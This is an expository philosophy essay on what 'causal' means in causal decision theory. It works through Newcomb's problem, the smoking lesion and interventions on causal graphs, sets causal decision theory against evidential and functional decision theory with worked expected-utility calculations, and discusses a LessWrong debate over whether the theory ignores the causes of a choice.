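# What "causal" means in causal decision theory, and whether the theory ignores the causes of a choice

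## Newcomb's problem and two rules for choosing

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a philosophical theory of rational choice, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. The two rules agree in most everyday choices, since an act is usually good news because of what it will bring about. They disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to bring about.

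Critics dispute the word "causal" in the theory's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that the philosopher Brian Hedden has proposed calling it "counterfactual decision theory" instead. Other critics think it should be called acausal because it sets aside the causes of a choice. To find out what an act would bring about, a follower of CDT supposes the act while leaving everything the act does not affect as it was, including whatever made the agent choose. But "acausal" already has a standard use in this field, and in that use CDT is the one theory the word does not describe.

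### The two boxes

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle constructed by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed which the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box if the guess was one-boxing or left it empty if the guess was two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that nothing anyone does now will change what is in the opaque box.

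| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked readers to suppose only that the prediction is almost certainly correct. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor that has been right 99% of the time. We take this to mean that a one-boxer has a 99% chance of finding the opaque box full, and a two-boxer has a 99% chance of finding it empty.

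The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so yields $1,000 more in either column of the table. (Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.) The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand.

### The two formulas

Both theories score an act by its expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. The outcome depends on the act and on the *state*, a fact about the world such as whether the box is full. The value of doing act A in state S is written u(A, S) and, for simplicity, measured in dollars. The theories differ in which probabilities they use as weights.

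In EDT the weight on a state is its probability given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S), summing over the states S.

Here P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A). It is the probability that the agent would give to S on learning that A is true, and revising one's probabilities in this way goes by the name of *conditioning*. For the two boxes this gives:

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
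- V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin.

In its simplest form, CDT requires a list of states that the act does not affect, and gives each of them the same probability whichever act is under consideration:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S).

The contents of the opaque box are a state of this kind. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. Then:

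- U(one box) = p × $1,000,000
- U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, and p drops out of the comparison. A few values of p show where the two theories part.

| Probability that the box is full | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A follower of CDT always compares two figures on the same row. A follower of EDT compares the one-box figure on the top row with the two-box figure on the bottom row, because the choice is evidence about which row is right. Both sides agree that it is evidence, but they disagree about whether the agent should use it in choosing.

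The condition that the act does not affect the states is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he will pass anyway, and wasted effort if he will fail anyway, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a state that studying does not affect. An agent facing the boxes would make a similar mistake by taking the states to be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with fixed probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The simple formula would then give $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same values as EDT. But the act affects whether the prediction is right. If the predictor guessed one-boxing, taking one box makes the guess right and taking both makes it wrong.

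CDT therefore needs a prior account of what affects what. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of EDT that its formula needs no such account. Probabilistic independence has an exact definition (A and B are independent when learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged), but many philosophers have found causal influence obscure. The formula above is the simplest of several that causal decision theorists have proposed, all of which give the same recommendation about the boxes.

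In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) pointed out that the two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Let q be the probability of a correct prediction, whichever way the agent chooses. EDT favours one-boxing when q × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is true when q is above 0.5005. Lewis derived this threshold and added that the prediction could be made at the same time as the choice or after it, provided that the choice has no effect on the prediction.

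One-boxers argue that their policy makes people rich. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational choice, and that every one-boxer with a million dollars could have had $1,001,000. Many two-boxers also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes the guess, but they maintain that the rational act is to take both boxes once they are on the table. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, accused EDT of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news" because the one-boxer acts to receive good news about a matter he cannot control.

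### Common causes and the smoking lesion

An act can be evidence about something it does not affect, usually because the two have a *common cause*. A common cause produces two events and so correlates them, although neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the natural candidate is the agent's state of mind when the predictor examined it, which led to the prediction and later to the choice.

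Philosophers often study common causes through a medical case, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Among people without the lesion, the rate is 1%. An agent is deciding whether to smoke. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

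If she has the lesion, smoking has an expected value of $11,000 and abstaining $10,000. If she does not have it, the figures are $991,000 and $990,000. These match the bottom and top rows of the table above, with abstaining in place of one-boxing. By CDT's formula, she should smoke. By EDT's formula, she should abstain if she treats her choice only as evidence about the lesion. Even a weak correlation produces this result. On these figures, abstaining has the higher expected value once it raises her probability of not having the lesion by a little over a tenth of a percentage point.

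Most people who consider the case think abstaining would be foolish, because the agent would give up a pleasure without lowering her chance of cancer. The Alignment Forum's page *Smoking Lesion* stipulates that smoking and cancer have no further correlation once we hold fixed whether the lesion is present. In symbols, P(cancer | lesion and smoking) = P(cancer | lesion), and likewise for people without the lesion. Statisticians and philosophers say the lesion *screens off* smoking from cancer.

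Causal decision theorists use the case to argue for taking the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. In both, a background process that the agent cannot influence settles whether she gets the large prize, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. If refusing the $1,000 is foolish in the first case, it looks foolish in Newcomb's problem too.

It is less clear how much the argument proves. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the agent should smoke but deny that the cases are alike, because the predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. They point out that a follower of CDT would bind herself to one-box if she could do so before the prediction, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but would refuse to bind herself to abstain from smoking, since that would do nothing for her health. Some defenders of EDT reply instead that their theory does not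 recommend abstaining. If the lesion works by producing a craving, then an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. This reply seems right for an agent who can recognize her own motives, but it is weaker for an agent who cannot, and that is the case in which the example is most damaging to EDT.

### Drawing the causes

A *causal graph* makes these structures easier to see. It consists of variables, each standing for some matter that could go one way or another, joined by arrows that run from causes to their direct effects. The lesion case has a simple one:

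smoking ← lesion → cancer

The absence of an arrow between smoking and cancer means that neither directly affects the other. The graph for Newcomb's problem has the same fork in it, with a longer branch on one side:

choice ← agent's earlier psychology → prediction → contents of the opaque box

Two more arrows run to the agent's winnings, one from the choice and one from the contents of the box. A graph like this, together with probabilities for its variables, can serve as the agent's *world model*, a description of which things depend on which and how likely each state is. Some versions of CDT score an act by an intervention on the graph, written do(A = a), that sets the act's variable from outside.

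Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. If it is true, every choice has earlier causes that were enough to produce it, and an agent who supposes that she chooses differently is supposing something that the actual past and laws rule out.

### "Acausal" in the standard sense

CDT and its rivals disagree most sharply under determinism, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Lewis showed that this is Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. Each player can take a sure $1,000 by defecting, and each will get $1,000,000 if and only if the other player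 cooperates.

Now suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic computer program, far apart and running on identical inputs. No signal can pass between them before both have chosen. Unless there is a malfunction, they will do the same thing, and each copy knows this. Should a copy that cares only about its own money cooperate?

CDT recommends defecting, because a copy's act does not affect the other copy's choice, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other copy chooses. Lewis accepted this conclusion however similar the players are, even if they are certain that they will decide alike. EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperating is conclusive evidence of getting a million dollars and defecting is conclusive evidence of getting a thousand. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason. It holds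 that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Both copies run the same procedure, so on this view each copy's choice settles what both of them do.

Those who cooperate find CDT's comparison perverse because half of its outcomes (one copy cooperating while the other defects) will not happen. Those who defect answer that, even so, nothing this copy does causes the other copy's million or the lack of it.

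The recommendation to cooperate is *acausal* in the standard sense when it rests on the link between the copies, because it then gives weight to a dependency between an act and something the act does not affect. A theory is acausal if it counts such dependencies, whether as evidence, as in EDT, or as the common output of a procedure, as in FDT. CDT is not acausal in this sense, and its defenders regard that as the point of the theory.

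### Effects of an act, causes of an act

Gallow remarks in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that there is confusion about the sense in which CDT is causal. Part of the trouble is that "causal" can raise two questions. The first is whether a theory counts only an act's effects for or against it. The second is whether the theory considers the act's causes. On a causal graph, the first question concerns the arrows that lead out of the choice, and the second concerns the arrows that lead into it.

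The standard sense of "acausal" concerns the effects of a choice, as does Lewis's label for EDT, "noncausal decision theory." He chose that label because EDT determines what is best to do without mentioning causal relations. The critics who would call CDT acausal are asking about the causes of a choice. They notice that in the lesion case, CDT's formula counts the pleasure of smoking but gives the lesion the same probability whether or not the agent smokes, even though the lesion makes people smoke.

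The answers can differ for a single theory. EDT's formula contains no causal notion, yet an agent who uses it in the lesion case reasons from her act back to its probable cause, and from there to her health. An agent who follows CDT may know just as much about the lesion and may also accept that smoking would be evidence that she has it. *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (Gallow 2020) describes orthodox CDT as holding that an act can inform the agent about factors outside her control, but that she should not take that information into account when deciding what to do.

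## The charge that causal decision theory ignores the causes of a choice

The proposal to call CDT "acausal" comes from the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an introduction to the field by lukeprog and crazy88 on the discussion site LessWrong. In an exchange about Newcomb's problem, one commenter suggested that the theory perhaps "should be called 'acausal' because it in fact ignores causes of the decision", and added that it breaks down its own world model to do so.

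The remark came out of an argument about notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes an act's expected utility with weights of the form "the probability of this state *if* the agent does this act". A follower of EDT reads the "if" as conditioning, while a follower of CDT reads it as a supposition and works out how likely the state would be if she did the act, without treating the act as something she has learned. The critic asked what such a probability could be in a world with deterministic laws when the agent is not going to do the act. Another commenter replied that the probability was well defined and that the only puzzle was what it meant intuitively.

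### The argument from deterministic laws

The critic's argument is short, and it is easier to assess in steps. The letters here stand for states of the world.

1. Some time before the choice, the world is in state A.
2. The laws of nature turn A into a later state B, in which the agent does what she actually does. Say she takes both boxes.
3. To weigh the alternative, she supposes a later state C, in which she takes one box. C is different from B.
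4. As a follower of CDT, she keeps everything that her act does not affect. Her act does not affect the past or the laws, so she keeps A and she keeps the laws.
5. A and the laws together imply that the later state is B. She has supposed that it is C. She can therefore prove that B and C are the same, which contradicts step 3.
6. If she wants to suppose C without contradiction, and to keep the laws, she has to start from a different earlier state, A′, which the laws turn into C.

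The critic conceded that one could design the reasoning so that nobody reaches the proof in step 5, but thought the agent would still draw false conclusions from false assumptions.

Steps 2, 5 and 6 depend on determinism. If the laws are instead probabilistic, and state A gives the agent a 99% chance of taking both boxes and a 1% chance of taking one, then taking one box is unlikely but possible, so she can suppose that she does it while holding A fixed, without contradiction. A weaker complaint remains. Suppose there are two equally likely earlier states, A and A′, and that A′ reverses the chances. If the agent learned that she had taken one box, she would become 99% confident that the earlier state was A′. But when a follower of CDT supposes that she takes one box, she leaves the probability of each state at 50%.

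Step 4 is open to dispute even if determinism is true. Many philosophers hold the past fixed by letting the supposed act begin with a small violation of the actual laws. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some apparent problems for CDT, in cases where the agent knows the consequences of her choice in advance, are problems for theories of supposition instead. The contradiction might be another such problem.

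If the argument works, it weakens the comparison that leads to two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the states are the two pasts the agent might have.

| | Past that leads to one-boxing | Past that leads to two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 (ruled out) |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (ruled out) | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more in each column, but the past that heads each column now makes one of its outcomes impossible. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) poses the puzzle in this form, with a prediction algorithm that determinism makes perfectly accurate, and presents the result as a conflict between two answers that both seem logical.

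The agent need not believe anything contradictory, since she does not know which column she is in. If she knew her full past and the laws, and could do the calculation, she could deduce what she was going to do. EDT could not then compare her options, because its formula divides by the probability of the act, and the act she was not going to do would have probability zero. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) similarly argues that only one option is consistent for someone with perfect knowledge of the agent and the environment, so the question of what to do becomes trivial unless that person sets some of the knowledge aside. Every theory of choice therefore needs an agent who is ignorant of some of the causes of her choice, and the critic's objection to CDT must be about how she should treat the pasts she cannot rule out.

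### Who supplies the model

Elsewhere in the thread, commenters argued over whether to blame CDT or the person applying it when the theory recommends taking both boxes. The user incogn started this argument by objecting that Newcomb's problem did not belong in *Decision Theory FAQ*. According to incogn, the story makes two incompatible claims, that the predictor is perfect and that the agent is free to choose after the prediction. If we keep only the perfect predictor, the story is about an engineer who test-runs the agent's code before filling the box, and the agent should submit code that one-boxes. If we keep only the free choice, the predictor might as well have based its guess on somebody else because of a bug, and the agent should take both boxes. Keeping both claims, incogn thought, requires an unstated assumption, such as backward causation.

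An opponent answered with a causal graph of three variables:

prediction ← algorithm → choice

The algorithm is the procedure the agent uses to decide. The predictor examines the algorithm before the algorithm produces the choice. No arrow joins the prediction to the choice. According to the opponent, a follower of CDT alters the choice but nothing before it. The choice is the *action node*, the variable at which the agent compares her options.

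In incogn's view, this amounted to giving CDT a bad model and then complaining about the answer. A decision theory picks the best option given a model, and finding out how the world works and putting that into the model is a separate task. Someone who knows that algorithm, prediction and choice always agree should build that agreement into the model. incogn suggested doing this by either moving the action node back to the algorithm or replacing the graph with a list of the payoffs for each choice. The arithmetic for each model follows. The first row assumes that the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to having a one-boxing algorithm.

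| What the agent sets | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The choice, in the three-variable graph | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The algorithm, in the same graph | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The choice, in a list of two outcomes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, setting the choice leaves the algorithm at 0.5, so the box still has a 0.5 chance of being full. In the second row, setting the algorithm fixes both the prediction and the choice, because arrows run from the algorithm to both. The last row has no separate prediction. Adding one back would require an arrow from the choice to the prediction, which, as the opponent pointed out, would be backward causation.

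Much of this dispute is verbal, as both sides said. Neither contested the arithmetic. incogn granted that CDT two-boxes when applied to the choice in the three-variable graph, and denied only that this was a problem for CDT. The opponent was right about the name. Philosophers use "causal decision theory" for a rule that compares acts, and a rule that compares algorithms is a different theory, even though it also traces effects along arrows. The opponent thought that incogn had in effect reinvented one such theory. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* represents the decision-maker as a computational process that may be correlated with others. The resulting theory one-boxes, but agrees with CDT about Solomon's Problem, a case of the same type as the smoking lesion.

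The parties also disagreed about what an agent in front of the boxes can decide, and a change of vocabulary would not resolve that. The opponent held that she can decide whether to take one box or two, but that it is too late for her to choose which algorithm to have. incogn held that treating the choice as free to vary while the algorithm stays fixed changes the puzzle into one in which the predictor can be wrong. incogn also said that applying a decision theory to a deterministic system is like applying one to billiard balls. This seems to go too far. As the opponent replied, the output of the agent's algorithm is fixed before it runs, but the agent does not know the output until she has worked it out. She can compare options as long as she doesn't know which she will take.

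The claim that decision theories must take their models as given raises a problem that incogn did not discuss. If the modeller may write any reliable correlation into the list of outcomes, she may do the same for the smoking lesion. Suppose the correlation there is perfect, so that everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody without it smokes or gets cancer. The two-outcome model then assigns $1,000 to smoking and $1,000,000 to abstaining, and CDT, applied to that model, recommends abstaining. Yet incogn thought the lesion trivial on "a sensible, CDT model", which presumably means a model on which the agent smokes. To get that answer, the modeller needs a rule that only the effects of an act may vary with the act. This is CDT's own rule, and it also excludes the two-outcome model of Newcomb's problem. CDT is therefore not neutral between models in the way that incogn's defence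 requires.

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* discusses a more careful version of this thought, a suggestion by Meek and Glymour that everyone should calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities, and that CDT and EDT do not disagree about the norms of rational choice. If everyone uses one formula, the different recommendations must come from different descriptions of the act. One describes it as an ordinary event with ordinary causes, and the other as an intervention, which is independent of the causes that would usually produce it.

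### Consistent histories and the smoking lesion

The critic who wanted the name "acausal" had an alternative to CDT in mind. In one example, a robot has to predict whether it will tip over if it commands its arm to pick up a box of unknown weight. The critic would start from the supposed commands and use the laws of physics to reason back to whatever must have preceded them, then forward to everything else that follows from it. People often reason backwards too. When a window shatters and a rock flies in, they conclude that someone threw it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes that she takes one box would reason back to an earlier self who was going to take one box, then forward to the prediction and a full box. She would compare only *consistent histories*, which are complete courses of events that obey the laws throughout.

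Another commenter asked whether this was just EDT, with the agent conditioning on the act. "In a way", the critic answered, though it did not look like EDT as people usually present it. Once probabilities come in, the objection seems correct. Suppose the agent lists every history that she cannot rule out, with a probability for each. Her score for an act is then the average value of the histories in which she does it:

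Σ P(history | act) × u(history), summing over the histories.

This is EDT's formula with histories in place of states. The consistency requirement is redundant, because an agent who is sure of the laws already gives probability zero to any history that breaks them.

The method should then have the same trouble with the smoking lesion as EDT. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that the payoffs are the same as before.

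- Smoking: 0.6 × $11,000 + 0.4 × $991,000 = $403,000
- Abstaining: 0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × $990,000 = $598,000

An agent who compares consistent histories and knows only these figures will abstain.

The critic replied by asking how a lesion could become correlated with the output of a decision theory. If the lesion acts through the theory's inputs, the agent will smoke. This is in effect the reply about cravings that some defenders of EDT give. If the lesion does not act through the inputs, the critic thought, some being like Newcomb's predictor must be adding and removing lesions to match people's decisions.

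This defence has some merit. Two people who run the same deterministic procedure on the same inputs will choose alike, so we cannot tell from their choices which of them has the lesion. A correlation across the population must come from differences in inputs or procedures, and an agent who knows her own inputs and procedure has that evidence before she acts. But the hard version of the case can arise without a designer. A gene that affected both a person's arteries and how she weighs risks would be enough, if she could not tell whether she had it. The defence also requires a degree of self-knowledge that undermines the method, because an agent who knew her inputs and procedure completely would have only one consistent history left and no others to compare it with.

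### Deciding as finding out

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a LessWrong post from July 2018 or earlier, uses a similar method to build an account of choice in which nobody changes the world by deciding. On this account, people are like passengers watching a landscape go by, and what feels like making a choice is learning which possible world is actual. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has two possible worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a two-boxer who is not rich. The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy also has two, because a world in which the copies choose differently is as impossible as one in which 1 = 2.

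One reader objected that cars have real steering wheels, and that people who deny that humans decide anything readily ask what a driverless car decided before it crashed. The objection seems right, because a choice can have sufficient earlier causes and still have effects. The picture also gives the agent little guidance. She finds out which world she is in by choosing, so she still needs some way to choose.

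The post does supply one, which is to list the worlds and compare their average values, but in the smoking lesion the result again depends heavily on the probabilities. The post concludes that the agent does better by smoking, assuming that people without the lesion get no pleasure from smoking. With the usual payoffs, this holds only if smoking is almost no evidence of the lesion. The post seems to meet this condition by connecting the cancer with the *desire* to smoke and treating that desire as settled before the choice, which is the reply about cravings again. The desire screens off the act from the cancer only in some causal structures, so the structure matters to the answer, though the post dismisses it as irrelevant.

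The post's method disagrees with EDT in one case. A homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor sends her a letter if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or if she has termites and will not pay. Under EDT, she should pay when the letter arrives, because paying is then proof that she has no termites. The post's method also counts the worlds in which no letter arrives. Let p be the probability of termites. A homeowner who would pay loses $1,000 whenever she has no termites, and one who would refuse never loses it, so refusing is better on average by $1,000 × (1 − p). The methods differ because the post compares policies from a standpoint before the letter came. Consistency does not explain the difference, since paying and refusing both belong to consistent histories.

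### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint against CDT under the heading "impossible interventions". A follower of FDT, they write, does not imagine that her decision procedure could give different outputs today and tomorrow on the same input, just as she does not imagine that 6288 + 1048 could have different sums this week and next. So she never considers a case in which she takes one box even though a competent predictor examined that procedure yesterday and expected her to take both. A follower of CDT has to consider such cases, because she imagines changing her act while the prediction stays the same.

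The undated essay *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* places the impossibility in physics rather than arithmetic. In its example, Chell, a deterministic robot that follows CDT, faces the two boxes and considers two worlds, one of which does not follow from her present state. Either something earlier is different in that world or Chell breaks the laws of physics in it. CDT allows no differences before the act, so Chell must break the laws. But CDT also keeps the laws as they are, because Chell's act does not cause them to change. The essay concludes that Chell has imagined a world whose events violate its own laws, and it calls such a world contradictory rather than merely counterfactual. It proposes using the critic's A′ instead, a world in which Chell's initial state was different.

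Another of the essay's examples raises a problem for this remedy. Hal, a deterministic robot, shoots a man. He would not have done so if a car had hit him first, if his finger had jammed, or if his program had contained a rule against it. The essay says that the right alternative depends on what we want to know. The same must be true of Chell. If her program was always going to make her take one box, the predictor will have seen this and filled the box. If a stray fault too small for the predictor to detect makes her take one box at the last moment, the box is empty. Both histories can obey the laws from beginning to end, so consistency does not establish that the box would have been full, unless the predictor is perfect by stipulation. With a fallible predictor, the agent has to decide how much weight to give each history, which CDT and EDT already disagreed about.

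The essay also points out, correctly, that people accept sentences such as "if her lungs were black, then she would have lung cancer", although the colour of the lungs does not cause the disease. This shows that *backtracking*, or reasoning from a supposition to a difference in its past, is a normal part of speech. It does not show that backtracking is a good guide to action, since changing the colour of the lungs would not treat the cancer. In the 2013 thread, incogn's opponent had already noted that a version of CDT that allowed backtracking in Newcomb's problem would recommend taking one box, and that it would be hard to say when backtracking is allowed.

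The essay first attributed its remedy to FDT, then withdrew the attribution in an update. Jesse Clifton had pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares suppose a different output for a mathematical function, not different initial conditions. Chris_Leong observes that this is inconsistent too, since it assumes that f(x) equals b when it equals a. If contradiction were enough to disqualify a supposition, FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it would be disqualified along with CDT. They describe both theories as performing surgery on a world model, breaking some correlations and preserving others, and they are best read as objecting that CDT breaks the wrong ones.

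Chris_Leong also offers an explanation of why CDT's supposition works as well as it does. CDT supposes that an agent who is, say, a defector up to the moment of decision then "magically" cooperates. This is inconsistent, but it is a simple approximation to a consistent story in which she was different all along, and in most decisions the earlier difference would not have altered anything else that matters. The approximation fails when something in the environment has responded to what she was like, as Newcomb's predictor has. A two-boxer will not accept this account of the failure, because she thinks CDT's answer about the boxes is correct. But the account does identify the unusual cases in which the two suppositions lead to different choices.

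### Contradiction, lost information and the name

The 2013 comment conflates three charges that can be true or false independently. One is that a follower of CDT supposes something contradictory. This charge depends on determinism and on the premise that she must hold both the past and the laws fixed. If she may suppose that either was different, she can avoid the contradiction, but she must then explain which difference is the right one to suppose.

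The charge that CDT discards information about the causes of a choice does not depend on determinism. It applies equally to the agent with chancy laws. She would learn a good deal about her past from taking one box, but she does not use this when she compares her options. It is less clear whether the information is lost altogether, because she might use what she knows about the causes of her choice earlier, when she judges how likely the box is to be full, and leave it out only when she compares her options.

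The complaint about the name does not follow from either of these. An agent can reason inconsistently about effects and still be reasoning about them, which is all that "causal" means in its standard use. The name could also be wrong without any other fault in the theory, if the best statement of the theory turned out to need suppositions about what would happen but no notion of cause.

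## How an intervention removes the causes of a choice from the calculation

In many recent versions of CDT, an agent supposes an act by intervening on a causal graph. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* explains the idea with the assassination of President Kennedy. Someone who learned that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy would conclude that somebody else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. Someone who instead wonders what would have happened if Oswald had decided not to shoot keeps everything before Oswald's decision as it was, changes the decision, and works out what happens from there. Writers on decision theory often call this change *surgery*. The notation for it, do(A = a), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

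### The calculation, step by step

Suppose that everyone who faces Newcomb's two boxes has a disposition, T, either to take one box or to take both, and that half of them have each disposition. The prediction matches the disposition 99% of the time. The act, A, always matches it. The contents of the opaque box follow from the prediction, so one variable, B (full or empty), can stand for both. The graph is:

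A ← T → B

Two more arrows run from A and B to the agent's winnings. The agent follows four steps to work out how likely the box is to be full if she takes one box.

1. She writes the joint probability of the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable. Each factor is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. Here, P(T, B, A) = P(T) × P(B | T) × P(A | T).
2. She deletes the factor for the act, P(A | T). What remains, P(T) × P(B | T), is a *truncated factorisation*.
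3. She sets A to "one box" wherever it still appears.
4. She recalculates whatever lies downstream of the act. In this model, that is only her winnings.

The first step assumes the *causal Markov condition*, which is that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. The table compares the result with that of conditioning.

| Disposition | Opaque box | Original probability | Conditioning on one-boxing | Intervening to one-box |
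|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| One box | Empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Both boxes | Full | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Both boxes | Empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| *Total for a full box* | | *0.50* | *0.99* | *0.50* |

Intervening to take both boxes also leaves the chance of a full box at 50%. CDT therefore values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

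Conditioning on one-boxing eliminates the rows in which the agent is disposed to take both boxes. Intervening keeps every row at its original probability, but makes the agent take one box even in the rows where she was going to take both. Half of the probability now belongs to cases that were impossible in the original model, in which someone disposed to take both boxes takes one. So the agent changes her model only by removing the arrow from T to A.

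We can also see this by writing out the chance of a full box under each method, summing over the two dispositions:

- Conditioning: P(full | one box) = Σ P(T | one box) × P(full | T)
- Intervening: P(full | do(one box)) = Σ P(T) × P(full | T)

The formulas differ only in the weight they give to each disposition. The causes of the choice remain in the calculation through P(T), although the critic who said that CDT breaks its own world model was right that the intervention removes the arrow into the choice. An agent who is 90% sure that she is a one-boxer will give the box a 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2% chance of being full, and she will use that figure for both acts.

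An intervention keeps the arrows that lead from the act to its effects. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* gives the example of a fortune teller who can read people's destinies in their palms. An agent can pay $10 for surgery that will give her a lucky palm. She gets $100 if her destiny is good and $10 if it is bad, and she thinks the odds are even. A follower of CDT replaces the variable for the operation with a constant, first "yes" and then "no", and recalculates each time. Setting it to "yes" guarantees a good reading, because the reading depends on the palm. Her destiny doesn't depend on the palm, so its odds stay even, and she expects $45 with the operation and $55 without it.

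### Impossible combinations and real effects

We sometimes need combinations that cannot occur to find out what an act does, even when there is no predictor, so giving them half of the probability is less perverse than it may seem. *Intervention*, a textbook chapter, describes a person whose potassium deficiency gives her spots in her vision and makes her crave a banana, which she then eats. The spots lead to a headache unless she eats a banana. Since she eats one whenever she has the spots, she never gets a headache.

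Suppose she is deficient one day in five and wants to know whether the bananas help. She has no headaches, whether or not she eats a banana that day, so conditioning on what she eats would suggest that bananas make no difference. If she intervenes on her model instead, she deletes the rule that connects the deficiency to the banana, sets the banana to "no", and keeps the other rules. She finds that she would have a headache one day in five. This is the right answer, and she reached it by considering a day when she is deficient and skips the banana, which never happens under the model's original rules.

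A defender of EDT would probably tell her to take the deficiency into account. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes this as the general strategy of sophisticated versions of EDT, which in effect condition on whatever is responsible for a misleading correlation. The strategy fails here because calculating the probability of a headache, given that she is deficient and skips the banana, requires dividing by the probability of that combination, which is zero. EDT can avoid the problem if she sometimes skips the banana by accident, but the bananas would prevent headaches even if she never skipped one.

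Vassend's own argument for CDT is that the best act is sometimes one that does not influence the outcome the agent wants, and that EDT cannot allow for this. He presents his examples as ordinary situations without the peculiar correlations of Newcomb's problem, but the banana example illustrates the point too. The agent's chance of a headache is zero as things stand, and it stays at zero if she intervenes to eat a banana. Eating the banana is still better than skipping it, because skipping it would raise the chance to 20%. Conditional probabilities cannot behave like this, because the overall chance of a headache is a weighted average of the chance given a banana and the chance given no banana. If one of these equals the overall chance, the other must too. The two probabilities that come from intervening do not have to average to the overall chance, because neither describes what happens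 when the agent is left to her habits.

### Choices as interventions

None of this requires us to think that anybody's choice really is an intervention. Some philosophers do think so, using a technical definition of "intervention". A causal graph usually leaves out some of the causes of each variable. Modellers collect these omitted causes in an *error term*, which has to be independent of the causes in the graph. An intervention is an omitted cause that can fix the variable's value and affects other things only through that variable. If a medical trial pays volunteers to take a pill, the payment is an intervention. People who take pills of their own accord may be unusually careful about their health, but taking the pill for money is no sign of this.

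In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Meek and Glymour used this definition to support their suggestion that CDT and EDT share a norm and differ only over whether a choice is an intervention. In the Newcomb graph, we can represent the intervention with a new variable, I:

I → A ← T → B

No causal path connects I with T, so learning that the agent has intervened to take one box gives no evidence about her disposition. The probability of a full box given I is 50%. Using EDT's formula with I in place of A then gives her CDT's recommendation. Meek and Glymour thought an agent should find out what kind of situation she is in and calculate accordingly. They did not say that every choice is an intervention.

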